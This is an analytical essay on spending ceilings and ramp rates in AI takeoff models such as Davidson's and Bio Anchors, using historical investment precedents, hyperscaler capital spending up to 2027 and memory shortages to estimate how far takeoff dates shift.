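The Manhattan Project and Apollo both support a low ceiling, but only Apollo is good evidence of how much a government is willing to pay. During the Manhattan Project, the United States was spending about a hundred times as much on the rest of the war. It could have given the project far more money, so the project's cost mostly reflects what was needed to build the bomb. Congress, by contrast, began cutting Apollo's budget before anyone had landed on the Moon. Governments may spend even less without a war or a race against a rival. For example, American spending on energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s peaked at 0.5% of the federal budget.

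Private booms are closer to the present situation because investors funded them before they earned revenue. They support a ceiling somewhere between 1% and 10% of national output, depending on the case and on whether the ceiling is a brief peak or a lasting level. That second distinction matters a lot in takeoff models such as Davidson's, where spending can stay at the ceiling indefinitely. The American railway average of 2.4% over two decades is a better precedent for such a ceiling than the railway peak of nearly 6%.

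The way companies raised money also contributed to the British peak. Odlyzko explains that investors paid a small deposit on each share and then had to pay the rest in "calls" as construction went on. Share prices peaked in mid-1845, but spending kept rising until 1847, when many shareholders were paying for decisions they had made two years earlier. Companies built about half of the roughly 8,000 miles of new line that Parliament had approved. The railways cost more and attracted less traffic than investors had expected, and many people lost their savings.

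Heavy losses for investors do not prove that a country spent too much. Wachter and Wachter, who consider American railways the closest precedent for AI, note that US companies abandoned about 63% of their peak track mileage, but decades later and mostly because of competition from cars and motorways. GDP per person had nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. For predicting spending, though, investors' losses matter more than the benefits to everyone else, because investors who lose money stop investing.

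Railways also last much longer than chips. Ulmer assumed that they wore out at about 1.5% a year, while Wachter and Wachter assume 25% for AI capital. If the capital stock were worth 30% of annual output, replacing what wears out would take about 0.5% of output a year for railways and 7.5% for AI. Railway spending could therefore collapse and leave a working network behind. Replacing worn-out AI chips would take a high share of output even after a large stock had stopped growing, so a short boom on the scale of the 1840s would not supply much compute for long.

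War produced by far the highest shares. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) shows military spending peaking at 42% of national income in the United States, 55% in Britain, 61% in the Soviet Union and at least 70% in Germany. Governments reached these levels with taxes, rationing and control over what factories produced. A large part of the money went on soldiers' pay, food and fuel, which are not investment. These shares therefore show how much output a government can redirect in an emergency, but they are poor evidence of how much investors would choose to spend on chips.

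Even governments fighting for survival could not always reach a high share. Italy's military spending never exceeded 23% of output, and Japan's was only 33% in 1942. Harrison attributes this largely to their dependence on imported coal, oil and other materials, which the Allies cut off. A government trying to mobilise its economy for AI might have a similar problem, because it could not replace missing chips or chip-making machines just by spending more.

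Price changes complicate the wartime figures as well. Soviet factories learned to make weapons more cheaply while food became more expensive, so military spending took a much smaller share of output at current prices than it would have at pre-war prices. The price of computing has also fallen quickly for most of its history, so a constant share of output could buy a rapidly growing amount of compute. The share is therefore a poor measure of how much an economy devotes to AI in physical terms.

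China is the best example of a large economy that has kept investment high for a long time. It has invested more than 40% of its GDP in most years since the early 2000s, with a peak of about 47% around 2011. This total includes housing, roads, factories, power plants and everything else, so low returns on one type of project did not have to end the boom, because the money could move to another. China's record shows that consumption can stay below 60% of output for two decades, but it does not show whether a single technology could absorb that much investment.

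### From a national share to a world one

Davidson's and *GATE*'s shares refer to world output, and almost all the historical ones are national. The conversion looks simple:

share of world output = share of national output × country's share of world output

American military spending in 1943 is a good example because Harrison provides most of the figures. US GDP that year was $1,399 billion at 1990 prices, and military spending was 42% of it, or about $590 billion. Harrison gives no world total, but his 1938 figures for the great powers, their empires, China and the main neutral trading partners add up to about $3.7 trillion. With the missing countries included, world output was probably a little over $4 trillion.

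By 1943, the great powers' combined GDP had grown by about $640 billion. If output elsewhere stayed the same, the world produced about $4.7 trillion that year, 30% of it in the United States. The American war effort took 42% of US output, or between 12% and 13% of world output. An error of 10% in the world total would change this share by about one percentage point.

Adding Britain, the Soviet Union, Germany, Italy and Japan by the same method brings the total to about $1.4 trillion, or 29% of world output. Countries such as Canada and China would add a little more. A world share of 10% or even 24% therefore has a precedent of sorts, but it took the largest war in history, with every great power mobilising at once.

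The conversion gives much smaller numbers for private booms. British railways took up to 10% of British output in the 1840s, but Britain produced only about 7% of world output, so the railways took well under 1% of world output. American railways took about 0.5% of world output in 1871. AI investment is almost 1% of world output, which is already a larger share than any private boom in the table reached at its peak.

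These converted figures should not serve as world ceilings either, because they leave out what other countries were spending on the same technology. In the telecoms boom, the American share converts to 0.3% to 0.5% of world output, but Caslon puts telecoms investment across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at about $230 billion in 2000, or 0.7% of world output. The share of its own output that one country invests could become a world share only if every other country invested just as heavily.

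The world as a whole would find it harder to reach the shares that single countries have reached, because a country can draw on resources from abroad and the world can't. A country can invest more than it saves for as long as others will lend to it, and British savers helped to pay for American railways. During the Second World War, the United States sent equipment to Britain and the Soviet Union, and Germany took 30% to 40% of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway.

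### What a larger share would displace

World saving is about 26% of output and, apart from statistical errors, equals world investment. Any AI spending beyond its present share of output has to come from other investment, from consumption or from additional output. The next table shows the two extremes for a world economy that has not yet grown, with total output set to 100 and government services counted as consumption.

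| | AI | Other investment | Consumption | Total investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 25 | 74 | 26 |
| AI at 10%, other investment pays | 10 | 16 | 74 | 26 |
| AI at 10%, consumers pay | 10 | 25 | 65 | 35 |
| AI at 24%, other investment pays | 24 | 2 | 74 | 26 |
| AI at 24%, consumers pay | 24 | 25 | 51 | 49 |

If AI took 10% of world output without any increase in saving, other investment would fall by more than a third, to 16% of output. Much of today's investment only replaces buildings and machines that have worn out. If replacement takes about 15% of output, almost nothing would be left for new housing, roads or factories. Some of those factories would be needed to make chips and generate electricity for AI.

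Consumers could pay instead by cutting their spending by 12%. This would raise world saving to 35% of output, which is below China's rate. Spending 10% of world output on AI compute is therefore possible in accounting terms, but the world as a whole would have to save at a rate much closer to China's.

Davidson's ceiling is somewhat more demanding than this, because while the stock of chips is still growing, chip rent of 10% of GWP means chip purchases of nearly 14% of GWP. That is slightly more than half of current world investment. British railways took about the same share of national investment in 1847, but only briefly, and Britain was a small part of the world economy.

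At *GATE*'s 24% of output, keeping other investment intact would mean cutting consumption by nearly a third and raising world saving to 49%, higher than China's peak. Some wartime populations accepted larger cuts. On Harrison's figures, output left for non-military uses fell by about a third in Britain between 1939 and 1943, and by more than half in Germany, before counting aid and goods taken from occupied countries. It is hard to imagine voters or savers accepting such a cut in consumption for AI that had not yet raised their incomes.

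The United States sacrificed much less. Its non-military output was only about 6% lower in 1943 than in 1939, and had recovered by 1944, because total output had grown so quickly. Much of that growth came from using workers and factories that the Depression had left idle. The world economy has much less spare capacity today, but AI could provide the extra output. If spending on AI compute followed that growth, it could reach a high share of world output while consumption continued to rise.

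A gradual increase is also easier to absorb, even at ordinary growth rates. If AI's share of GWP rose from 1% to 10% over 12 years while GWP grew by 3% a year, the rest of world output could still grow by about 2.2% a year. People would get richer more slowly, but nobody would have to accept an outright cut. A planner who moves to 24% in the first year would have to cut other output.

In practice, interest rates and share prices would have to change enough for people to save more. Wachter and Wachter assume in their main model that global investors will supply as much capital as AI companies want at a fixed rate of return. This is reasonable while the largest American technology companies' capital spending equals about 14% of US private fixed investment, their forecast for 2026, but not for a worldwide expansion to 10% of GWP, when there would be no outside investors to supply the extra saving.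 Higher borrowing costs would make many AI projects unprofitable before spending reached the accounting limit.

### Is AI too different for precedents to apply?

One objection to all these comparisons is that no earlier technology promised to replace human labour in general. Railways replaced canals and stagecoaches, and fibre-optic cables made it cheaper to send data. Davidson therefore reasons from the world's wage bill, which is far larger than anything railway or telecoms companies could have hoped to capture.

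But investors in past booms also expected a transformation. Odlyzko describes how Charles Mackay, a journalist who had written a famous book on financial manias, became enthusiastic about the railway boom. In October 1845, Mackay called railways "a necessity of the age" that would bring great social and economic reforms. Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway at the time, and most commentators thought it would need 20,000 to 30,000. A minority, including Mackay, expected more than 100,000.

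The network reached about 20,000 miles only around 1920. The majority were roughly right about its final size but far too optimistic about how soon it would pay. Telecoms investors also struggled to predict their market. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) reports that new technology and regulation made the market's future very uncertain, and that forecasts of it proved highly inaccurate.

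This reply is strongest for the years before AI earns enough to pay for its own expansion. Spending in that period depends on what investors expect, and high expectations for earlier technologies never led people to put more than about 10% of national output into one of them. AI may prove more valuable than railways, but investors cannot observe that value in advance any better than earlier investors could.

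The objection becomes much stronger once AI does a large share of the world's work, because past booms are weak evidence of how much such an economy would spend on AI compute.

Even then, a large AI sector might need less than a tenth of world output for new equipment. In Wachter and Wachter's most extreme scenario, AI grows to 39% of the economy and long-run investment in it is about $3.2 trillion a year, less than 3% of current GWP. The scenario is based on five American companies and does not model AI replacing workers directly, so worldwide spending could be considerably higher. Still, what AI earns can differ greatly from what it costs to build, and a ceiling derived from wages depends on how close the two are.

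## How fast the share can rise, and how fast it has risen since 2022

Davidson's ramp rate of 22% a year after wake-up is a guess at how quickly the chip industry could expand if it tried its hardest. Growth since 2022 has been more than twice as fast, but much of it came from diverting existing chip production to AI and, more recently, from higher prices.

### Where the 22% comes from

Davidson had no direct evidence of how fast chip production could grow under extreme demand, so the *Takeoff speeds report* collects growth rates from four roughly comparable cases and adjusts each range by judgement. All the rates in this table are continuous.

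| Evidence | Growth rate | Range Davidson took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor industry revenue, 2012–2020 and 2018–2020 | 6–18% | 5–20% |
| TSMC revenue, 2011–2021 and 2019–2021 | 14–29% | 15–30% |
| Munitions production in the Second World War | 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Time to build a chip factory (2 to 5 years) | 14–35% | 10–25% |

The 22% is the average of the midpoints of the last three adjusted ranges: 22.5%, 25% and 17.5%. Davidson left out the industry's revenue because he thought demand had limited it. TSMC could grow faster than the industry by winning customers and hiring experts from its rivals. But its workforce had grown only 8% a year, and he doubted that TSMC could keep raising output by 30% a year without hiring faster.

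Davidson lowered the munitions range because countries had converted existing factories to make weapons, and he didn't think chip makers could do the same for cutting-edge chips. The last row assumes that the number of chip factories could double in the time it takes to build one, with each existing factory supplying the expertise for another. He calls this assumption aggressive.

A rate below 10% would surprise him because it seems very low for a world doing its best to make more chips. A rate above 40% would double production in less than 21 months, which he considers too fast for a complicated process that depends on specialised workers.

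His adjustments make little difference to the average. Without them, the midpoints of the same three ranges average 26%, and including semiconductor revenue lowers this to 23%. A bigger problem is that revenue can rise from higher prices as well as higher output. Davidson took TSMC's rapidly growing capital spending as a sign that its revenue was rising mostly because it was selling more.

He also considered the growth of the AI chip market, which was about 30% a year, but gave it no weight. He suspected that AI chips were displacing other chips on existing production lines, and that this growth would slow once AI chips made up most of the industry's output.

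The displacement went much further than he expected. Extrapolations at the time implied that the AI chip market would grow from about $20 billion to $300 billion by 2030. Gartner (2026), a market research company, expects semiconductor revenue of $1.6 trillion in 2026, with 36.5% of it, or about $580 billion, coming from AI data centres. That is almost twice the extrapolation for 2030, though it includes memory and other supporting chips.

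### Spending from 2022 to 2027

Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing products rose from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $38.9 billion in the next year and $102.3 billion in the year after that. Growth slowed the following year, when Nvidia earned $111 billion from these products in the first three quarters, an annual rate of $148 billion.

Capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) has grown more steadily. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* calculates that it grew by 70% per year after March 2023 and reached nearly $500 billion in 2025. Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion in 2027, and Wall Street's consensus is $1.1 trillion, according to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026).

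| Year | Hyperscalers' capital spending | Equivalent share of US GDP | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $290 billion | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 2025 | nearly $500 billion | 1.6% | 0.45% |
| 2026 | $794 billion | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 2027 (forecast) | $1.1–1.2 trillion | 3.3–3.6% | 0.9–1.0% |

The 2024 figure assumes 70% growth in 2025, and the 2026 figure is the Goldman Sachs estimate. The shares assume US GDP rises from about $29 trillion in 2024 to $33.5 trillion in 2027, and that GWP was $110 trillion in 2025 and grows by 3% a year. These budgets have grown by about 60% a year as a share of GWP since 2024. If total AI investment's share of GWP, now about 0.9%, kept growing at that rate, it would reach 10% in about five years.

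Capital spending sped up during 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion in the third quarter for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. That is 84% more than a year earlier, and also 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. They have mostly not given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. The investment bank Jefferies puts the analysts' consensus for the four in 2027 at $1.04 trillion, which would be about 42% more than in 2026, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026).

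Growth calculated from two different counts can be misleading, because companies and analysts treat leased equipment differently. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites a Bloomberg total of $359 billion for the same four companies in 2025. Comparing that total with their latest plans would suggest that spending doubled in a year. But Fitzgerald's figures, which include finance leases, imply that the four were already spending about $114 billion a quarter by the third quarter of 2025.

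Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a broader forecast from the research firm TrendForce. TrendForce expects capital spending by nine companies, four of them Chinese, to rise by 106% to $957 billion in 2026 and by another 60% in 2027. These figures imply a 2025 total of about $465 billion, which is less than Epoch AI counts for five of the nine, so the 106% may also partly reflect which spending TrendForce counts.

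National statistics show a smaller increase. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reported in June 2026 that US computing infrastructure had risen from 0.7% to 1.4% of GDP. The initial 0.7% was mostly ordinary computing, so this rise does not mean that AI investment doubled. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz 2026) uses a version of the measure that puts the total at 1.5%, and attributes about 0.8% of GDP to AI, almost all of it added since 2023. This estimate relies on an assumption about how much companies would have spent on computers without AI, but Epoch AI finds that its hardware component closely follows imports of graphics processors and Nvidia's sales to American customers.

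Goldman Sachs estimates American AI investment at 1.8% of GDP for all of 2026, more than twice the 0.8% estimated for the first quarter. If American AI investment rose through the year as fast as the four companies' spending, the full-year figure would be about 1.1%, so growth during the year would explain only about a third of the gap. The two estimates probably also differ in what they count as AI investment. By either estimate, AI's share of American output has risen by a few tenths of a percentage point a year.

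### The stock of compute has grown faster than spending

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of all AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will gradually slow to about 2.5-fold a year too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* already puts it at 2.6-fold over the latest year.

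There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Other suppliers' sales have not slowed. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful TPU models.

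If spending grows by 70% a year and each dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, purchases of computing power grow about 2.2-fold a year, slightly less than the observed 2.5-fold. Companies may have made up the difference by spending a larger part of their budgets on AI chips.

Davidson's 22% covers growth in the number of chips but not improvements in each chip, so the fairest comparison removes those improvements from the growth in computing power. Computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, and dividing that by 1.3 for improvements in each chip gives growth of 92% a year, or a continuous rate of 65%. That is about three times Davidson's central guess and far above the 40% that would have surprised him. Hyperscalers' spending grew at a continuous rate of 53%, which is also above 40%.

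This growth also fits poorly with *GATE*'s adjustment costs. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Even ignoring chips that wore out, *GATE*'s default equation implies that buyers would have paid an average of 39 times the frictionless price for the new compute. Dean's forecast implies that they paid about 1.3 times the frictionless price. It works out to about $40,000 for each H100-sized chip, including its share of the data centre. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second, so a dollar bought about 8 × 10^17 FLOP a year, compared with the 10^18 that *GATE* assumes before adjustment costs.

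This is probably because the equation compares new AI compute with the existing stock of AI compute, while the factories that made the new chips had been making other chips for years. Switching existing factories to AI chips avoids most of the cost of building new ones, but only while there are other chips to displace.

### Diverted production, higher prices and new factories

At its current growth rate of 70% a year, AI could use up the rest of the chip industry's capacity in about two years. AI data centres account for 36.5% of the industry's 2026 revenue, so taking all of it would increase AI's part 2.7-fold. In practice AI cannot take everything, because cars, phones and factories need chips too. Gartner expects AI data centres' share to reach 53% in 2030, which would add only about nine percentage points to AI's annual growth rate.

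Memory makers have already shifted further towards AI than the chip industry as a whole. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor, and servers need large amounts of ordinary memory. TrendForce estimates that HBM and server memory modules will use 51% of the 2026 supply of DRAM, the working memory in most computers, measured in bits (reported in Evertiq, 2026). Memory makers could favour AI customers at the expense of everyone else, so Davidson was only partly right that chip makers would be unable to refit factories as munitions makers had.

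High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes up about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, according to *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends* on the hardware blog Borecraft. Moving a production line to HBM therefore reduces the total amount of memory the world makes.

With less memory left for everyone else, prices rose sharply. In April, Gartner (2026) forecast that DRAM prices would rise by 125% in 2026 and that the shortage would last into 2027. By August, it expected semiconductor revenue to rise 92% in 2026, far above Davidson's 6% to 18% range. But memory accounts for $837 billion of the 2026 total, up from about $230 billion in 2025 on Deloitte's figures. Revenue from other semiconductors would grow by about 24%. That is a continuous rate of 21%, almost exactly Davidson's central guess for spending on compute. The comparison is rough, since Gartner and Deloitte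 may define memory differently and some of the 24% comes from higher prices.

Data-centre budgets have risen for the same reason. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) attributes about $25 billion of the $190 billion that Microsoft then planned to spend to more expensive components. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that in 2027 cloud companies will increase capital spending by 50% and memory's share of it will rise from 47% to 68%. Deloitte expects memory's share of hyperscalers' data-centre investment to be much lower, rising from 30% to 36%.

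These forecasts allow an estimate of how much of the 2027 increase is inflation. TrendForce expects the supply of server memory and HBM to grow by 27% that year. The breakdown below assumes that cloud companies' memory purchases grow at the same rate. It sets their 2026 spending to 100, which makes the increase 50.

| Source of the increase | Using TrendForce's memory shares | Using Deloitte's memory shares |
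|---|---|---|
| More memory | 13 | 8 |
| Higher memory prices | 42 | 16 |
| Everything else | −5 | 26 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

TrendForce's shares are hard to believe. If they were right, cloud companies would spend less on processors, buildings and everything else except memory in the middle of a boom. These companies would also buy about $940 billion of memory in 2027. Gartner and Deloitte both expect total memory sales to be only somewhat above $1 trillion that year, which would leave very little for phones and personal computers.

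Deloitte's shares are more plausible, and on those about a third of the increase in spending only covers higher prices. The remaining growth is 34%, or 29% as a continuous rate. The true figure is probably lower, because other parts are also becoming more expensive. Evertiq notes that high memory costs give Nvidia and other chip suppliers a reason to raise prices. So even if spending grows by 50% in 2027, hardware purchases will probably grow at a rate within Davidson's range of 10% to 40%.

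New factories are contributing less than that. Borecraft cites TrendForce estimates that the three main DRAM makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, will invest about $54 billion in 2026, which is small next to their industry's revenue. Much of it will go on HBM equipment and newer production processes, so the total supply of bits will grow by only around 15%. SK Hynix has brought forward one new factory, but it will start with only 10,000 wafers a month. Borecraft expects a new Micron factory in 2027 at the earliest and a Samsung one in 2028.

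*GATE*'s equation is less unrealistic at this slower pace. If production capacity expands by 15% in a year, the last unit in the equation costs 2.2 times the frictionless price. Gartner forecasts that DRAM prices will rise to 2.25 times their previous level. The match is partly luck, since 2025 prices were not frictionless and a shortage can push prices far above the cost of expanding capacity. But it suggests that the equation may describe the years after diversion better than 2023 to 2025.

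High prices will also encourage memory makers to build more factories, but these take years to build. Memory makers might therefore be able to expand faster after several years of very high demand than they have recently. Davidson's 22% was a guess about that later period, and nothing since 2022 tests it directly.

### What limits the pace now

Memory is the clearest shortage. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is "becoming a binding constraint as models scale", according to a July note from the Federal Reserve (2026). Evertiq reports that HBM contract prices could rise by 70% to 140% in 2027, although some buyers have signed long-term contracts that cap what they pay. The caps don't add supply, so buyers without them may have to pay more or wait.

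Finished data-centre capacity is scarce too. In October, Microsoft cut its spending forecast for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The cut was small, but Microsoft had the money and could not spend it on schedule.

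A lack of power has not yet stopped the largest projects. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that developers are taking some of the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years. OpenAI's total power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts. But these projects have the most money and political support, so they are weak evidence of how long smaller developers have to wait for a grid connection.

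Borrowing became a more serious concern during 2026. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had $62 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after operating costs and capital spending) over the four quarters to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, it was negative for all of them except Microsoft. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the year.

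Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies' capital spending over the same four quarters was roughly $640 billion, so meeting the consensus for 2027 would take about $400 billion more. Their free cash flow would cover only $62 billion of that. Unless their operations bring in roughly $340 billion more cash than they did over those four quarters, the companies will have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. S&P Global (2026) finds that the cash held by S&P 500 companies has been falling relative to their annual capital spending since 2021, when it peaked at 3.3 times that spending. It also reports that analysts expect the five hyperscalers to account for 52% of S&P 500 capital spending by 2028, up from 13% in 2020.

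In August, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier AI compute. Anthropic still seems to have no trouble financing compute. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year.

The evidence since August is less reassuring for the companies that build most of the data centres. In late October, Alphabet's share price fell almost 13% in a day, even though revenue from its cloud business had more than doubled. Investors were worried about slowing growth in search advertising as well as AI spending. In early November, Jefferies reported that lenders were charging more for the risk of lending to companies and seemed less willing to finance AI projects. Its strategist Christopher Wood thinks the spending race may peak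 in 2026 or at least pause.

The companies would struggle to cut spending suddenly in 2027 even if they wanted to. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026, and another $152 billion of obligations such as leases that had not yet started. These cover several years and include energy and inventory as well as data-centre equipment. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that the company could fund its plans.

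Supply therefore looks like a slightly tighter limit than finance at the end of 2026. The memory shortage also makes financing harder, because companies use up some of their borrowing capacity on higher memory prices without getting any more compute.

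## How far takeoff dates move when the ceiling changes

In a takeoff model, memory shortages, cautious lenders and a fixed ceiling all stop spending on compute from growing faster than the economy. Effective compute keeps growing because algorithms and chips still improve, but it grows more slowly. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much this delays AI that can do every cognitive task.

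### How to calculate the delay

The *Takeoff speeds report* restates growth rates from Bio Anchors, under which effective compute grows 84% a year before spending reaches the ceiling and 59% a year afterwards. If spending is already at the ceiling when takeoff begins, a takeoff of four orders of magnitude (OOMs) therefore lasts about 15 years instead of 11.

The delay is shorter when less progress remains. Suppose AI needs two more OOMs of effective compute, hardware improves by 28% a year and software by 31%. If spending grows by 22% a year, effective compute grows by 81% a year and the two OOMs take 5.7 years. If the ceiling limits spending growth to that of the economy, 3% a year, effective compute grows by 62% a year and the two OOMs take 7.4 years, a delay of 1.7 years.

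The same method shows how much time a higher ceiling could save. A ceiling k times as high eventually allows k times as much compute, so the saving is at most:

time saved = ln(k) / growth rate of effective compute at the ceiling

At 62% growth, raising the ceiling tenfold brings takeoff forward by up to 3.7 years, and raising it threefold by up to 1.8 years. The choice between 10% and 30% of gross world product (GWP), the two figures in Davidson's report, therefore matters less than it seems. The shift is smaller if AI can do every task before spending reaches the higher ceiling.

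### Starting from today's models

Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The largest published training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If training compute has since grown fivefold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, the largest run at the end of 2026 uses about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

The remaining distance depends on how much algorithms have improved since 2020. If they improved by 31% a year, today's largest run is about 7.5 orders of magnitude short. If their efficiency tripled each year, roughly the rate in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on Bio Anchors, it is about 5.3 short.

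The table shows how many years the rest would take if AI did not speed up research. Spending on compute starts at 1% of GWP, hardware improves by 28% a year, GWP grows by 3% a year, and the largest run uses a constant share of the world's compute. All rates are continuous, so tripling each year is a rate of 110%.

| Software progress | Ramp rate | Spending stays at 1% of GWP | 10% ceiling | 30% ceiling |
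|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 22% | 27.9 | 24.1 | 22.4 |
| 31% | 53% | 27.9 | 24.1 | 22.4 |
| 110% | 22% | 8.7 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 110% | 53% | 8.7 | 7.0 | 6.4 |

The ramp rate makes no difference when software progress is slow, because spending reaches the ceiling long before AI can do every task and is then the same at any ramp rate. With fast software progress, the ceiling has little effect. At a 22% ramp rate, spending is only about 4% of GWP by the time AI can do everything. At 53% it reaches 24%, so a 10% ceiling delays takeoff by about seven months and a 30% ceiling doesn't delay it at all.

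The speed of software progress seems to matter far more than the ceiling. Raising the rate of software progress from 31% to 110% cuts the time by about 15 years or more in every column, while raising the ceiling from 10% to 30% cuts it by less than two years. These calculations are too simple to be forecasts, and the requirement of 10^36 FLOP could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

The training share may also matter more than the ceiling. On the earlier estimate for 2025, developers could raise the share 20-fold to 100-fold before reaching Davidson's limit of 10%. That would bring takeoff forward by five to seven years if software progress is slow and by two to three if it is fast, without anyone making more chips. A tenfold higher ceiling brings takeoff forward by less than four years, even if software progress is slow.

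### How much did Cotra's ceiling delay her forecast?

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gives a median date of 2043 for AI that can do every cognitive task. Bio Anchors gives 2053 with the same distribution of training requirements. The higher spending ceiling is one difference between the models, but it can't explain most of those ten years.

Davidson attributes about six years to AI systems that speed up research and economic growth before they can do everything, and only about two to faster growth in the share of world output spent on a training run. Those two years include any effect of the ceiling, as well as the effect of concentrating more of the world's chips in one run.

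Davidson's model also lets developers compensate for a smaller training run by giving the trained AI more computing time. This brings his best-guess date forward by about five years. The effects add up to more than ten years because other parts of the model delay AI. The model also has a harder target, since AI could transform the world before it could do every cognitive task.

Removing Cotra's ceiling would move her median only about two years earlier. On her path, spending reaches the ceiling around 2046, and effective compute then grows by 59% a year until 2053. If spending kept growing at 28% a year, effective compute would grow at 84% and reach its 2053 level in just under five years, by about 2051. Spending would still be below Davidson's ceiling, which is four times higher, so raising Cotra's ceiling to his level would have the same effect as removing it.

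Davidson also compares the models at three specific training requirements:

| FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 2062 | 2050 |

In Bio Anchors, raising the requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP adds 12 years, or four per OOM, which is almost exactly what the formula predicts for spending at Cotra's ceiling. In the Full Takeoff Model, the same increase adds only six years, partly because AI is helping with research by then. However, Davidson gives the difference between the models in the last row as eight years, but the dates are 12 years apart, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. The effective FLOP gap also widens from three OOMs in the first row to six in the last. In his model, a wider gap brings full automation forward because useful AI arrives earlier and speeds up the remaining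 progress.

### What Davidson's sensitivity analysis shows

To find out which assumptions matter most, Davidson varied each one from a conservative to an aggressive value and held the others fixed. He lists the seven with the greatest effect on the length of takeoff, in this order:

1. The compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task
2. The effective FLOP gap
3. How much faster research goes when more people or AIs work on it at once
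4. How much software improves for a given amount of research
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. How much the tasks AI can't do hold up research
7. How far extra thinking time can replace training compute

The spending ceiling, the ramp rate and the training share aren't on the list. The list ranks items without giving amounts, so the ceiling may have just missed seventh place or had no effect at all. Epoch AI, which ran the simulations, calls the analysis "superficial".

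Varying one assumption at a time probably also understates how much the ceiling matters. With everything else at Davidson's best guess, AI can do every task before spending gets near 10% of GWP, so raising the ceiling changes nothing. The ceiling matters when combined with other assumptions, such as a high training requirement and fast growth in spending.

Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations that varied all the assumptions together, but probably few of them combine a high training requirement with fast growth in spending. He reasonably assumed that spending tends to grow more slowly when the requirement is high, because developers would already be spending more by then.

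A second set of simulations, which uses a median training requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, allows a rough estimate of how far a higher ceiling moves takeoff dates.

| | Median requirement of 10^36 FLOP | Median requirement of 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of full automation | 2043 | 2034 |
| 80th percentile | 2070 | 2044 |
| Median length of takeoff | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |

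Lowering the requirement by five OOMs brings the median date forward by almost ten years, or about two years per OOM. At the 80th percentile, where AI arrives late, each OOM brings the date forward by about five years. For a developer, being able to afford ten times as much compute has much the same effect as needing a tenth as much. A tenfold higher ceiling might therefore bring the date forward by up to two years in a typical simulation and five in a slow one. In a typical simulation, the change would usually be smaller because spending rarely gets that high.

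### When does spending reach the ceiling first?

A ceiling delays takeoff only if spending reaches it before AI can do every task. Starting at 1% of GWP, spending takes about 12 years to reach 10% at a ramp rate of 22%. If software improves by 31% a year, effective compute grows by 4.3 OOMs in that time. A ceiling of 10% therefore matters only if AI needs more than 4.3 OOMs of further progress.

At the hyperscalers' recent ramp rate of 53%, spending reaches the ceiling in less than five years, and effective compute grows by only 2.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) before then. If software progress is faster, with algorithms tripling in efficiency every year, effective compute grows by 8.4 OOMs before spending reaches the ceiling at the slower ramp rate, and by 3.8 OOMs at the faster one.

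The ceiling is most likely to matter if AI that can do every task needs a huge amount of training compute and software improves slowly. A wide effective FLOP gap can also make it matter, because investors may see AI's potential when it can do a few percent of tasks and spend heavily for many years before it can do the rest.

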